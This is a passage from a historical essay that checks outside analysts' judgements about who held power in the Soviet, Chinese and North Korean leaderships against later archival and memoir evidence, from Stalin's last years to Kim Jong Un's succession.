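Wheatcroft also warns against replacing the account of the moderates with one of a dictator who ignored everybody. Boris Bazhanov, a secretary of Stalin's who defected in 1928, recalled that Stalin would wait until everyone had spoken and then announce the conclusion most of them had been moving towards, so people came to think him wise. This is very close to Dahl's chameleon and may be a fair description of Stalin in the 1920s. By the 1930s his colleagues were taking their cues from him.

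Nicolaevsky had good information about Ryutin's programme, but his claim about who had power was wrong, which shows that an informant can be right about a secret document and still misunderstand the politics around it.

### Whether Stalin lost control after 1945

William McCagg argued in *Stalin Embattled* (1978) that Stalin came out of the war facing rival centres of power and had to struggle to regain control. Werner Hahn's *Postwar Soviet Politics* (1982) treated the decline of Andrei Zhdanov, the party secretary in charge of ideology, as the defeat of a moderate group by Malenkov and his allies. Both historians worked largely from the Soviet press, appointments and memoirs, which contained many signs of conflict. Zhdanov died in August 1948, and within a year many of his associates had lost their posts.

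Some of the archival figures seem at first to support the idea that Stalin was losing control:

| | 1946 | 1949 | 1951 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal Politburo meetings | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Decisions by polling the members | 1,084 | 2,398 | 3,214 |
| Days on which Stalin saw visitors | 102 | 111 | 47 |
| Days of holiday | 104 | 99 | 154 |

As Stalin aged, he saw far fewer people, while the number of decisions tripled. Wheatcroft thinks he increasingly relied on Malenkov, Beria, Bulganin and his older colleagues to run things in his absence. They must have settled many questions that he barely looked at.

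But Stalin got his way when it mattered to him. In October 1952 he told the Central Committee that Molotov and Anastas Mikoyan had serious political failings. He replaced the Politburo with a Presidium of 25 people, many of them much younger, and left both men out of its inner bureau. The other leaders did not know how he had chosen the new members, according to the Beria chapter of Torigian's *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (2022), a book about the power struggles after the deaths of Stalin and Mao.

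Stalin's colleagues reversed the change on 5 March 1953, while he was dying. They abolished the bureau, shrank the Presidium and returned Molotov and Mikoyan to the top. Historians can rarely see what a regime would have decided without its ruler, the p2 in Dahl's formula, but they come close in this case. His colleagues had not wanted the new arrangement and accepted it only as long as he could enforce it. Molotov had not even been able to keep his wife out of prison. Beria released her the day after Stalin's funeral.

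Drawing on the archives, Yoram Gorlizki and Oleg Khlevniuk argue in *Cold Peace* (2004) that Stalin stayed in control until the end and let committees of ministers handle much of the routine work. They also see a political logic in his late attacks on his colleagues. Wheatcroft is less convinced by that logic and describes a decline into erratic tyranny, but the two accounts are compatible on the question of control. McCagg and Hahn had found real rivalries, but the losers' fall from Stalin's favour did not mean that he was losing power.

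### Readings of the struggle from 1953 to 1957

Outsiders mostly identified the winners of the struggles after Stalin's death, but they often attributed the victories to policy. Torigian tests this explanation, which he calls the economic model, against an authority model. In the economic model, a leader wins by offering the best policies or jobs to a defined group of voters, such as the Central Committee, and the army and police enforce the decision. In the authority model, leaders win support through prestige, old loyalties and damaging information about their rivals. They also manipulate which body gets to decide, and the army and police have some choice about whose orders to obey.

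When Beria vanished from public life in June 1953, Western analysts looked for the cause in the riots in East Germany, and later accounts portrayed him as a radical who wanted to abandon socialism there. The documents show that his position on Germany was close to Molotov's. He also sent his colleagues reports on how badly Moscow was treating the non-Russian republics. According to one, the authorities had arrested, killed or exiled 270,000 Lithuanians, a tenth of the population, between 1944 and 1952. The Presidium endorsed his reports on Lithuania and Ukraine, and Khrushchev wrote a similar one about Latvia.

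The way Beria had got the information frightened his colleagues. He ran the Ministry of Internal Affairs, which gave him his own network of informants and the files on everybody else. Several colleagues believed that he had used such material against them before. His popular reforms made him look more dangerous. Senior officers arrested him at a meeting in the Kremlin and held him in a military bunker, where his own forces couldn't reach him. He never got to put his case to the Central Committee.

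Contemporaries who suspected a power struggle rather than a dispute about Germany were right. Beria seems to have misread his position. In a letter from prison, he reminded Khrushchev that they had always been great friends.

In March 1953 most Western officials doubted that Malenkov could take over Stalin's role, and the archives support that judgment. The archives also cast doubt on the idea that Malenkov was behind the altered photograph of himself with Stalin and Mao. Torigian reports that Malenkov complained to his colleagues about the picture and called for an end to the cult of personality. He could have been protecting himself after a failed manoeuvre, but it now looks at least as likely that an over-eager editor was responsible for the picture.

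The analysts who studied Malenkov's resignation in 1955 suspected that somebody wanted to dissociate him from a popular tax cut. They seem to have been right. At a closed Presidium meeting that January, a colleague accused him of courting popularity, and peasants had begun calling an overfull glass of moonshine a "malenkovskii". His real disagreements with Khrushchev were limited. Western observers had overestimated the importance of the dispute over heavy industry and consumer goods, although CIA analysts had doubted in their own study that policy was his only problem.

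Hardly anyone in 1953 expected Khrushchev to win the succession struggle. By 1955 the CIA and Myron Rush both recognised his strength, Rush partly from the capitalisation of his title. The archives confirm his rise and help explain it. Between March 1953 and February 1956 he replaced 45 of the 84 party secretaries who answered directly to the Central Committee, as Daniels's theory of the circular flow of power would predict.

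In June 1957 the Presidium voted seven to four against Khrushchev. He got the dispute moved to the Central Committee with the help of Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the defence minister, who used military aircraft to bring its members to Moscow. Zhukov then caused an uproar by telling them that Molotov and Kaganovich had approved the execution of 38,679 people under Stalin, and by reading out what the two men had written on a condemned general's plea for his life. The Central Committee kept Khrushchev and expelled his leading opponents, whom he called the "anti-party group".

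Western analysts learned the sequence of events fairly quickly. In the CIA's *Khrushchev and the "Anti-Party Group"*, a later reconstruction, the new material filled important gaps but left the basic outline unchanged. The usual explanation, that reformers had beaten Stalinists, has aged less well:

- Outsiders regarded Molotov as an opponent of better relations with the West. He was taking steps towards a settlement with Austria as early as the summer of 1953, and Khrushchev shared his caution about a treaty.
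- Molotov led the committee that reviewed the most sensitive cases of Stalin's victims. After he left, it made no decisions for a long time.
- Khrushchev, who had denounced Stalin in February 1956, told a New Year's Eve reception that December that "we are all Stalinists".

Torigian argues that the plotters' main grievance was Khrushchev's habit of bullying his colleagues and rushing decisions through. Even Zhukov wanted to limit Khrushchev's powers, and proposed replacing the post of first secretary with a less powerful one, secretary for general affairs.

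Torigian's case is persuasive, but it has two weaknesses. Some of his evidence that the differences were small comes from Molotov and Kaganovich when they were defending themselves against expulsion and had good reason to play them down. There was also at least one open policy dispute. In March 1957 Molotov sent the Central Committee a memorandum attacking Khrushchev's plan to break up the industrial ministries, a highly unusual step for a Soviet leader. Molotov probably hoped for support from the ministers and deputy ministers on the committee, who stood to lose their posts in Moscow.

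Votes also mattered, though less than the party rules might suggest. Zhukov flew in a larger body that could outvote the majority of seven, rather than arresting them. Torigian allows for this and describes Soviet politics as a "knife fight with weird rules". Khrushchev had spent years choosing regional secretaries who sat in that larger body, so patronage may have helped him as much as Zhukov's prestige. Historians still disagree about who was indispensable. Abramova, in *The Military Factor in Internal Political Struggle in the USSR*, gives the key role to Zhukov. Brown (2025), in *'She Saved Him'*, argues that Western accounts have overlooked Ekaterina Furtseva, one of the few women to reach the Soviet leadership.

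Four months after the June crisis, Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov. A CIA study described the dismissal as unexpected, because Zhukov had seemed to be at the height of his popularity. An analyst who believed that control of the army had decided the June crisis would have been less surprised, since on that view Zhukov alone could decide the next crisis.

### Rush's limited dictator

By the early 1960s many Western scholars thought Khrushchev was safe. Rush (1962), in *Khrushchev's Limited Dictatorship*, called him a dictator but gave four reasons why his power was limited. He had to justify his policies to the Central Committee and the party congress. He needed the cooperation of administrators and professionals. He had neither Lenin's prestige nor the authority Stalin had won in the war. He could not frighten his subordinates with the threat of terrible punishment.

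In October 1964, while Khrushchev was on holiday on the Black Sea, his colleagues agreed to remove him. They called him back to Moscow and announced that he was retiring because of age and poor health. The Harvard Crimson's *The Russian Succession* (1964) acknowledged that scholars at Harvard had to rethink their assumption that nobody inside the regime could remove an entrenched Soviet dictator unless he died or lost his mind.

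Rush's judgement was clearly better than Harvard's, but he did not predict a coup. Torigian's *'You Don't Know Khrushchev Well'* (2022) uses newer archival sources to argue that the outcome was far from certain. The plotters thought the move was very risky, the timing mattered, and Khrushchev could have taken countermeasures. If he had, he might have died in office, and Rush's paper would now look like an underestimate of his strength.

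The removal is still useful evidence. Suppose that a limited dictator has a 10% chance of losing power to his colleagues in any year and a fully dominant one has a 1% chance (the figures are invented). Over three years the risks are about 27% and 3%. The limited dictator is still unlikely to fall, but he is nine times as likely to fall as the dominant one. Someone who had thought the two descriptions equally plausible in 1962 should have given Rush's a probability of about 90% by the end of 1964.

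The four limits didn't matter equally. The Central Committee, which had saved Khrushchev in 1957, merely approved his removal once the Presidium had agreed on it. The lack of terror looks more important. Khrushchev had sent the losers of 1957 to minor posts and let them live, so the men who moved against him in 1964 knew that if they failed, they would probably lose their careers but not their lives.

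### The scorecard

| Judgement | Evidence at the time | What the documents show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderates restrained Stalin in the 1930s | Nicolaevsky's secondhand account | Departmental quarrels, but no sign of a moderate faction that could block him | Wrong |
| Stalin was losing control after 1945 | Press debates, demotions, the fall of Zhdanov's associates | He delegated far more, but won the conflicts he cared about | Wrong on control, right that rivalries existed |
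| Beria fell over policy on Germany | The riots of June 1953 | His policies were close to his colleagues'; they feared his police and his files | Mostly wrong |
| Malenkov would not become a second Stalin | No general secretary's title, several men sharing power | Colleagues treated his popularity as a threat and removed him | Right |
| Khrushchev was the strongest leader by 1955 | Appointments, titles, Malenkov's resignation | He had replaced over half of the key regional secretaries by early 1956 | Right |
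| Reformers beat Stalinists in June 1957 | Khrushchev's attack on Stalin, the official charges | Policy differences were mostly small; prestige, patronage and the army mattered more | Right about the winner, doubtful about the reason |
| Khrushchev was a limited dictator | Rush's analysis of his position in 1962 | Colleagues removed him in 1964, at some risk to themselves | Mostly right |

Outsiders were better at judging who was strong than at explaining why. Appointments and titles gave them some evidence of who was strong. To explain why, they depended on what the leaders said in public, and the winners usually described their victories as victories for the correct policy.

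The table does not show how often analysts were right. People still discuss these judgements because they were influential or striking, and nobody has collected the thousands of ordinary forecasts that analysts made over the same decades. Suppose analysts made 100 forecasts and got 30 right. If later writers remember 60% of the successes and 10% of the failures, they will remember 18 successes and seven failures, an apparent success rate of 72%.

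The release of old files can make this worse. When the CIA declassified over 19,000 pages of analysis in 2001, commentators quickly found examples of foresight. Tully (2001) quotes Kenneth Allard, a retired army intelligence officer, who objected that one can always find some such document in retrospect. He asked where the agency's bold predictions were if it had seen the Soviet collapse coming. The same files included this sentence from 1953: "We have no reliable inside intelligence on thinking in the Kremlin."

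## The Chinese record from the Cultural Revolution to Deng

The Chinese Communist Party's central archives remain largely closed, so historians of Mao Zedong and his successors rely on memoirs by leaders' secretaries and relatives, interviews with retired officials, some provincial records, and document collections that the party has edited. Teiwes (2024), in *Understanding Elite Politics Through Relentless Research*, admits that even the best of these sources rarely reveal what happened in the Politburo Standing Committee. Conclusions about Chinese leaders are therefore less certain than those about Soviet leaders. Torigian recalls that when a Chinese scholar scolded the historian Roderick MacFarquhar for leaving out a particular meeting, MacFarquhar replied that he hadn't known about it.

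### Whether Mao was in command in 1966

In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a drive to industrialise quickly and move peasants into communes. It led to a famine that killed tens of millions. Afterwards Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, and Deng Xiaoping, who ran the party Secretariat, handled most daily business. In 1966 Mao turned on both men in the Cultural Revolution, a campaign in which young Red Guards attacked party officials. He may have been purging a party he had always controlled or trying to regain control he had lost.

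CIA analysts portrayed Mao both as directing the Cultural Revolution from a position of power and as using it to regain power. A POLO study of February 1967, which the CIA later summarised, judged that Mao had taken the initiative at each stage and that the changes were mainly a purge he directed and only secondarily a "power struggle". The chapter headings of the CIA's *Mao's "Cultural Revolution"*, finished in October 1967, describe a comeback in which Mao is attacked in July 1959, retreats until August 1962 and then counterattacks. Three years later, the CIA's *The Cultural Revolution and the New Political System in China* called it extraordinary that Mao had needed a second revolution to seize power after 17 years as leader.

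The comeback theory drew partly on Red Guard newspapers, which accused Liu of having opposed Mao for many years. The party's official history made the same claim and called the conflict a "two-line struggle". But the Red Guards were attacking Liu and had a strong motive to exaggerate his resistance. In a 2023 Democracy Paradox interview, *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is*, Torigian says people still see Chinese history as a two-line struggle "because that's the story the Chinese tell".

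Conflicts from before 1966 are better evidence. In July 1959 Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, criticised the Great Leap in a letter to Mao. Mao turned the leadership against him, and Peng lost his post within weeks. This is the "attack" in the CIA's chapter heading. In 1962 several senior leaders favoured letting families farm their own plots, but they dropped the idea when Mao objected. Mao did accept other retreats from the Great Leap, and in October 1966 he complained that Deng had not consulted him since 1959. He was attacking Deng at the time, so the complaint may not be fair. Liu and Deng probably had a good deal of real authority over routine matters, because Mao paid less attention to them, but they gave way when he insisted.

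Mao's whereabouts were a poor guide to his power. He spent most of the period from November 1965 to July 1966 away from Beijing, preparing the Cultural Revolution, while some foreign observers wondered whether he was ill or had lost control. The official ranking of leaders was more useful. In August 1966 Liu Shaoqi fell from second place to eighth, and Lin Biao, the defence minister, moved up to second. The ranking correctly showed whom Mao had turned against, although it might have looked the same if he had been winning back lost power.

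In *The CIA's Analysis into Mao Zedong's Health, Succession, and the Cultural Revolution* (2024), Nicholas Miller concludes that the agency misread the chaos, Mao's health and the likely successors. His criticism is fair on Mao's health and the successors, but the judgement of February 1967 has held up well. Analysts made it less than a year into the campaign, before most of the Red Guard revelations had reached them.

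### The factional model

In his 1973 article *A Factionalism Model for CCP Politics*, the political scientist Andrew Nathan offered a general theory of why Chinese leaders fought. In his model, a faction is a chain of patron-client ties. The leader recruits followers one by one, and they recruit followers of their own. Such a chain can't grow very large, because orders become garbled on the way down and the people at the bottom owe the leader little. So no faction is strong enough to destroy the others for good.

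If this is right, leaders will treat defeated rivals mildly, since they may need them as allies later. They will spend more effort blocking rivals than pursuing their own policies, and policy will swing back and forth as alliances change. Nathan knew that the Cultural Revolution did not fit this pattern, and treated it as a departure in which Mao brought in forces from outside the elite.

Tang Tsou, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, objected in 1976 that this exception was too large. Chinese leaders had repeatedly tried to win outright, and some had succeeded. He also thought Nathan had underestimated formal organisation, because informal groups usually formed among people who already worked together in the party or the army. In a later article, Tsou described elite Chinese politics as a game to win all, whereas Nathan saw a balance of power.

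Mao's record fits Tsou's objection better. He prevailed over Peng in 1959, Liu in 1966, Lin's allies in 1970 and Deng in 1976. If he had led one faction among equals, with an even chance in each fight, he would have won all four only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). This calculation exaggerates the strength of the evidence, because these are famous cases and Mao chose when to fight. But the last case is striking because Mao still removed Deng and promoted Hua Guofeng when, according to *Keeping The Party Going* (Laflamme, 2026), he could no longer speak and communicated in writing. The people who carried his messages may have influenced him, though they had no authority except his.

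Later historians found that the factions competed mainly for Mao's approval. He often left his wishes unclear, so ambitious or frightened subordinates guessed at them, and sometimes guessed differently. Outsiders could easily mistake these different guesses for opposing programmes.

### Whether Lin Biao was a rival or a reluctant heir

In April 1969 the party wrote Lin Biao's name into its constitution as Mao's successor. The CIA's *Lin Piao and the Great Helmsman* (January 1970) concluded that he was a devoted Maoist who would probably succeed Mao and would try to follow the same revolutionary course. In December 1970 another study in the agency's POLO series pointed to his many military protégés and warned against dismissing his potential for holding power.

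By then Lin was in trouble. At a Central Committee meeting in Lushan in August and September 1970, some of his allies pressed for China to have a head of state again, although Mao had said he didn't want one. Mao rebuked them and purged Chen Boda, one of his own former secretaries, who had sided with them. Outsiders knew little about the dispute. On 13 September 1971 Lin died when his plane crashed in Mongolia, apparently on the way to the Soviet Union. The authorities cancelled that year's National Day parade but did not publicly confirm his death until the summer of 1972.

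The party said Lin had plotted to murder Mao. Western scholars doubted parts of this but mostly accepted that he had been an ambitious politician fighting for power. In 1996, Teiwes and Sun's *The Tragedy of Lin Biao* disputed almost all of this account.

| Question | Usual Western account | Teiwes and Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Did Lin want to be Mao's heir? | Yes, and he manoeuvred to get and keep the position | No, Mao pushed him into it and later cast him aside |
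| What did he want from the Cultural Revolution? | He promoted it forcefully | He supported it in public but privately preferred less chaos, especially in the army |
| Was Premier Zhou Enlai his enemy? | Yes, Zhou organised a coalition against him | No, Zhou accepted his higher rank and Lin left Zhou's work alone |
| Did he want the army to run China? | Yes, while Mao and Zhou wanted civilians back in charge | There is little sign of it |
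| Did he oppose Mao? | Yes, at least from 1970 | No, he followed Mao's wishes as far as he could work them out |

Their evidence comes largely from the memoirs of people who worked in Lin's house and from interviews with party historians. In the winter of 1966–67, Lin advised a friend who was about to fall from power to be "passive, passive and again passive". His public statements, which his Western biographers had relied on, are poor evidence of his opinions. Other people wrote his best-known article, on "people's war", and he put his name to it.

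The evidence for the plot is also poor. A party historian told Teiwes and Sun that the authorities had put together the coup plan, "Project 571", from the confessions of people who had worked with Lin's son. The name came from a scrap of paper with the number 571 on it. General Wu Faxian, an important witness at the trial in 1980–81, reportedly regretted inventing some of his testimony to please his interrogators. Teiwes and Sun think Lin most likely knew nothing of any plot, but they don't claim to be certain.

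Their account draws on Lin's former secretary, who was sympathetic to him, and on interviews with unnamed historians, which readers can't check. The Five Books page on which MacFarquhar recommends the book says a plot was very unlikely because it went against all of Lin's earlier behaviour in the Cultural Revolution. That argument is strong for 1969 but weaker for September 1971, when Lin, who had always been passive, might have acted out of desperation.

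The CIA was probably right in January 1970 that Lin was loyal, but wrong that he would succeed Mao. Its analysts gave too much weight to his title and his protégés, neither of which could protect him once Mao stopped trusting him. In November 1972, after his death, a POLO study concluded that the main issue behind his purge was whether soldiers or civilians should control the political system. Teiwes and Sun agree that this caused friction but doubt that Lin was pushing for military rule. Outsiders seem to have overstated the role of policy in the quarrel, as they did in the Soviet case.

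The signs of Lin's fall were more reliable. By August 1972 the CIA had counted about 200 military leaders who had disappeared from view since 1971, though party documents had named only 30 of them as members of Lin's group. With so many missing, a major purge was almost certain. Analysts could not infer from the absences what Lin had wanted, but Mao had prevailed on either account of Lin's motives.

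### Whether Hua Guofeng was only a stopgap

When Mao died on 9 September 1976, his heir was Hua Guofeng, who had spent most of his career in Hunan province and had come to Beijing only in 1971. Hua's best-known claim to the succession was a note in which Mao had written "with you in charge, I am at ease". The historian Stéphane Malsagne, whose biography of Hua was reviewed by Laflamme, thinks the note was genuine but probably referred to a particular task.

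Within a month of Mao's death, Hua had arrested Mao's widow, Jiang Qing, and three of her allies, who together were known as the Gang of Four. Marshal Ye Jianying, the defence minister, secured the army's support, and many accounts described him as the real organiser. Torigian gives more weight to Hua's position. Hua was the first to suggest the arrests, and Ye told him they would have been difficult without his approval as first vice chairman. The article *"Smashing the Gang of Four" Revisited* also treats Hua as a central actor, but describes him as the leader of the faction that usurped power.

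Outsiders came to see Hua as a dull Maoist who served as interim leader until Deng took over. In the usual story, he tried to keep Deng from returning, committed the party to Mao's policies through a slogan called the "two whatevers", and lost to Deng's reformers at the Central Committee's Third Plenum in December 1978.

The "two whatevers" slogan came from an editorial of 7 February 1977, which promised to uphold whatever decisions Mao had made and follow whatever instructions he had given. Analysts took it as a signal against Deng. Teiwes, drawing on a chronology of Hua's career that Warren Sun compiled over 25 years, gives a more ordinary explanation. The Politburo had approved Deng's return on 6 January, a month before the editorial. The editorial told officials to study two texts that both encouraged economic construction, and its writers added the "whatevers" as a general expression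 of loyalty to Mao. Deng himself had Ye say in September 1979 that all Mao's policies had been correct.

Later editing made the conflict look sharper. Deng's *Selected Works*, published in 1982, opens a talk of September 1978 with an attack on the "whatevers". The official chronology of his life, published 22 years later, puts the attack about two-thirds of the way through a discussion mostly about economic questions. An analyst who compared slogans in the *Selected Works* would have been relying on a version edited by the side that won.

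Analysts also saw the return of purged officials as a series of victories for Deng, although Hua took an interest in several of these cases and was already preparing to clear Peng Dehuai's name before the Third Plenum. Even people inside the leadership made mistakes about who had blocked whom. Chen Yun, a senior economic planner, believed Hua had kept him off the Politburo in 1977, until he learned in 1981 that Deng had done it.

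The month-long conference before the Third Plenum is harder to interpret. Teiwes says that Hua and Deng had planned it together to shift the party's attention to the economy. On 25 November 1978 Hua cleared many victims of earlier campaigns and won great praise. A day later, liberal participants turned on Wang Dongxing, a vice chairman associated with the "whatevers", which damaged Hua because the "whatevers" editorial had appeared under his leadership. Teiwes thinks Deng tried to calm things down, while Torigian thinks he sometimes manipulated pressure from lower in the party. They agree that Deng's policies did not simply defeat Hua's at the meeting.

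Torigian reports that Hua Guofeng refused in April 1978 to speak out on ideological disputes because a statement from the party chairman would end the debate too early. This weakens the evidence from that year's debate about practice and truth, which seemed to show Hua and Deng on opposite sides. Torigian finds no real policy differences between them. Laflamme keeps more of the older view, noting that Hua still praised class struggle and sent nearly two million young people to the countryside in 1977. Laflamme also blames Hua for trying to create a personality cult, whereas Torigian says that others, especially Ye Jianying, did most of the promoting.

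On this evidence, Hua was a real leader from 1976 to 1978. He made important decisions, including the arrests, the opening to foreign trade and, in April 1979, the approval of special economic zones, which many people credit to Deng. But he had few ties to the army and had not helped lead the revolution, which made him vulnerable once Deng, who had both advantages, decided to move against him.

### How Deng prevailed

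On 1 August 1977 the army celebrated its founding with a show in Beijing. A huge portrait of Deng appeared on the backdrop, and the crowd stood to applaud, although he had been back at work for less than a month. The party centre issued a notice calling this a serious political incident, and staff officers laughed at it. Torigian takes the story from the son of a general whom the party had purged along with Deng, so the source was hardly neutral. The story nonetheless describes a small conflict that Hua lost, since he commanded the army as chairman of the party's Central Military Commission and its officers ignored a warning from the leadership he headed.

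Deng later strengthened his hold on the army. According to Torigian, he used the army to promote the campaign about practice and truth, and his decision to attack Vietnam in February 1979 showed the elite that it obeyed him. The war was a better sign of who held power than any slogan, because commanders had to risk their men and their careers to follow orders.

Another sign came that March at a conference on party theory. Hua was due to give the closing speech, but Deng wanted to set strict limits on criticism of the party and asked Hua to announce them. Hua told him that he didn't quite understand the theory and suggested that Deng give the speech himself. This account comes from Hua's son, as reported by Teiwes.

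Teiwes dates Deng's quiet purge of Hua to late 1979. Hua lost the premiership in September 1980 and his two remaining top posts in June 1981, without fighting back. Two sources whom Torigian considers highly credible told him that in June 1980 Ye had asked Hua whether they should "do another smashing of the Gang of Four", meaning a coup against Deng, and that Hua refused. If the story is true, Deng's victory was less inevitable than it looks, though nobody knows how many soldiers would have followed Ye.

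Torigian uses Hua's loss to Deng to argue against the idea that leaders win by offering the most attractive policies or compromises. Hua was the more conciliatory leader. In a May 1978 memo, Michel Oksenberg, a China specialist at the White House, called Hua the "reconciler" and Deng the "ass-kicker." The memo described their temperaments accurately, but a reader who expected Hua to win would have been wrong.

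### Ruling without the top post

| Date | Hua's main posts | Deng's main posts |
|---|---|---|
| October 1976 | Party chairman, premier, chairman of the Military Commission | None; under house arrest |
| August 1977 | The same | Party vice chairman, vice premier, chief of the general staff |
| July 1981 | Party vice chairman | Party vice chairman, chairman of the Military Commission |
| November 1987 | Central Committee member | Chairman of the Military Commission |

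Hua held all the highest titles at first but couldn't keep them. Deng never became party leader, head of state or premier, yet by 1981 he had displaced Hua, who had been both party leader and premier. Official lists misleadingly placed Deng third both in 1977, behind Hua and Ye, and in 1982, when Hu Yaobang was the party's general secretary.

Foreign governments noticed the mismatch between Deng's title and his power fairly early. In January 1979 President Carter received Deng, officially a vice premier, with honours close to those for a head of state. Analysts could also see that the new premier, Zhao Ziyang, was a Deng protégé and that officials presented the main reforms as Deng's ideas. This last sign was the weakest, because officials such as the planner Gu Mu later admitted crediting Deng with work Hua had done.

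Deng had authority before he became chairman of the Military Commission, and the post gave him a legal way to use it. As chairman he formally commanded the army, so he was not quite a ruler without office. Accounts of his power often cite the chairmanship as the explanation, but Hua had held the same post for nearly five years, and it had not made officers loyal to him.

Removals were better evidence of who held power. In January 1987 Hu Yaobang resigned as general secretary after Deng and other party elders turned against him. Later that year Deng left the Standing Committee, and the new general secretary, Zhao, seemed to hold the country's top political post. On 16 May 1989, during the student protests in Beijing, Zhao told the visiting Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that the party had secretly agreed in 1987 to keep referring its most important questions to Deng.

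The next day the members of the Standing Committee met at Deng's house. Zhao opposed using martial law against the protesters, and Deng decided in favour of it. Accounts differ on whether the committee had formally split beforehand. *The Tiananmen Papers* (2001), a collection whose authenticity some scholars dispute, describes a divided committee, while Zhao says in his secretly recorded memoir that it never took a formal vote. In both versions Deng made the final decision, although he no longer belonged to the committee. Troops forced their way into central Beijing on the night of 3 June, and Zhao lost his posts that month.

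The martial law operation in Beijing in 1989 was the clearest case under Deng of party rank conflicting with military command. Zhao Ziyang was general secretary and first vice chairman of the Military Commission, so he outranked Deng in the party but stood directly below him in the army's command. At least one senior commander, Xu Qinxian of the 38th Army, refused to lead his men into the city, but the operation went ahead without him.

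Deng's power still had limits. He consulted other retired leaders about martial law, and two of them, Chen Yun and Li Xiannian, reportedly proposed Jiang Zemin as Zhao's replacement. Over the next two years, officials who distrusted markets slowed his economic reforms. He seems to have had the final say on the army and the top posts, but had to bargain with the other elders over much else.

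## The North Korean record

Historians of Deng's rise could interview retired officials and the children of generals. Foreign researchers can't do that in North Korea, and the party there has never opened its archives. Analysts who study the leadership in Pyongyang mainly use five kinds of evidence:

- Funeral committee lists. When a senior figure dies, state media name the officials organising the funeral, roughly in order of rank.
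- Reports of the leader's inspections, with the names of his companions.
- State television, including repeats of old documentaries, from which editors sometimes cut disgraced officials.
- Satellite images, which can show where the leader's train is but not who gives the orders.
- Defectors and informants inside the country. They may describe private conversations, though often at second or third hand.

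Intelligence services also have spies and intercepted messages, but they can miss even major events. Kim Jong Il died on the morning of 17 December 2011, and the American and South Korean governments learned of it two days later from the official announcement.

### The succession of 2011–13

Kim Jong Il's heir, Kim Jong Un, was in his late twenties and had held senior posts for only 15 months. Goldring and Ward recall that Victor Cha, a former White House official, predicted that the regime would collapse within weeks or months. Many others expected it to survive with Kim Jong Un as a front for older men. *North Korea military, uncle to share power with Kim's heir* (Lim 2011) quoted an unnamed source who said that Kim would rule jointly with the army and his uncle by marriage, Jang Song Thaek. In *Uncle Jang emerges as real power in North Korea* (Kirk and Coonan 2011), South Korean analysts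 called Jang "the regent" and said he would tell Kim what to do. Yoo Ho-yeol of Korea University told the reporter Kim Young-jin (2011) that Kim Jong Un "has to rely on" Jang to keep control.

They had little evidence for this beyond Jang's age, family ties and posts. State television showed him in a general's uniform for the first time, which the Los Angeles Times (2011) took as a hint that he would be the link to the army. The Associated Press (2011) saw Kim Jong Il's last published photograph, taken on a supermarket escalator, as a sign of how important Jang and his wife were to the heir. But Jang was only 19th on the funeral committee list, which suggested that he was less important. The Council on Foreign Relations was more careful and thought it unclear whether the way North Korea was ruled had changed at all.

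On 28 December Kim Jong Un and seven other men walked beside his father's hearse. An analyst quoted the next day called them his "inner circle".

| Escort | Post at the time | What became of him |
|---|---|---|
| U Tong Chuk | Acting head of state security | Lost his post in March 2012 |
| Kim Yong Chun | Defence minister | Lost the ministry in April 2012, but received a state funeral in 2018 |
| Ri Yong Ho | Chief of the general staff | Lost all his posts in July 2012 |
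| Kim Jong Gak | Acting head of the army's political bureau | Became defence minister, lost that post in November 2012, and returned to run the bureau for a few months in 2018 |
| Jang Song Thaek | Vice chairman of the National Defence Commission | Executed in December 2013 |
| Kim Ki Nam | Party secretary for propaganda | Demoted in October 2017, died in favour at 94 |
| Choe Thae Bok | Party secretary | Demoted in October 2017 |

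Lankov (2012) pointed out in *Disappearance of generals* that after a year all four officers had lost their positions and all the civilians had kept theirs. Although the line-up accurately reflected whom Kim Jong Il had trusted, it poorly predicted whom his son would keep. The men's later lives also vary more than the phrase "curse of the funeral seven" suggests.

The generals' removal at first seemed to support the forecast of a regency. In *The Kim Family Reigns*, Mansourov (2012) credited Jang with forcing them out and wrote that expectations of a regent had "proved to be correct". Jang had risen to fifth place in the official order, and the Politburo had just put him in charge of a new sports commission, which Mansourov thought he might turn into a rival centre of power. But in 38 North's *North Korea* (2013), Mansourov wrote that the same appointment may have been the start of Jang's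 decline, because sport mattered so much less than security. If the appointment was as likely during a rise as during a decline, its likelihood ratio is about 1 and it is evidence of neither.

Two other signs were better. In January 2013 Kim discussed new UN sanctions with his top security officials, and Jang was not there. In May Kim sent Choe Ryong Hae, the head of the army's political bureau, to China as his envoy, although foreigners regarded Jang as Beijing's main contact. Mansourov says observers ignored such signs because they already believed that Jang was the power behind the throne. His explanation is fair and also applies to his own earlier article, but he picked out these signs after Jang had fallen.

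On 8 December 2013 the Politburo stripped Jang of every post, and the next day state television showed guards arresting him at the meeting. Editors had already removed him from documentaries. On 13 December the state news agency announced that a military tribunal had convicted him of plotting a coup and that the authorities had executed him immediately. The state's account is unusually good evidence because it admitted that the leader's own uncle had turned against him, which the regime would hardly have invented for foreigners, and because nobody has seen Jang since. Details from other sources were less reliable. DW's *North Korea* treats the famous story that Kim had Jang fed to dogs as a hoax.

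Jang was clearly not controlling Kim by the end of 2013, but he may have had a good deal of influence before then. ICAS's *Current Political Dynamics Inside North Korea* describes Kim in December 2013 as still surrounded by gatekeepers who managed his outside contacts only to some extent, and as able to turn to other officials for advice. Jang's execution also does not show who wanted him dead. Mansourov thought Kim did, but he also described a theory that Choe Ryong Hae had turned the army against Jang.

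### The claim that a party department ruled

The defector Jang Jin-sung, once a propaganda poet for Kim Jong Il, gave a third answer. He said power lay with the Organisation and Guidance Department, which handles party appointments and watches officials. Kim Jong Il had filled it with his own people, and in Jang Jin-sung's account they stayed loyal to his memory and made the decisions, which his son then signed. Jang Jin-sung argued that the department had destroyed Jang Song Thaek, its old rival. He also noted that one of its deputy directors, Hwang Pyong So, had become head of the army's political bureau in spring 2014.

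In *Kim Jong-un*, a newspaper debate with Jang Jin-sung, Madden (2014) replied that the leader enforced his will through the department, but granted that aides controlled which papers Kim read and whom he met. A third participant, Christopher Green, thought Kim was both supreme leader and puppet, because he and the elite needed each other.

Korhonen (2014), in *Is He or Is He Not?*, also concluded that Kim was a figurehead, but did not say for whom. Korhonen compared Kim to Japanese emperors whom everybody revered while officials governed. The evidence came from state films, in which a narrator talks over Kim and viewers almost never hear him. Kim's speeches contained no policy, he met no foreigners on serious business, and he never made state visits abroad.

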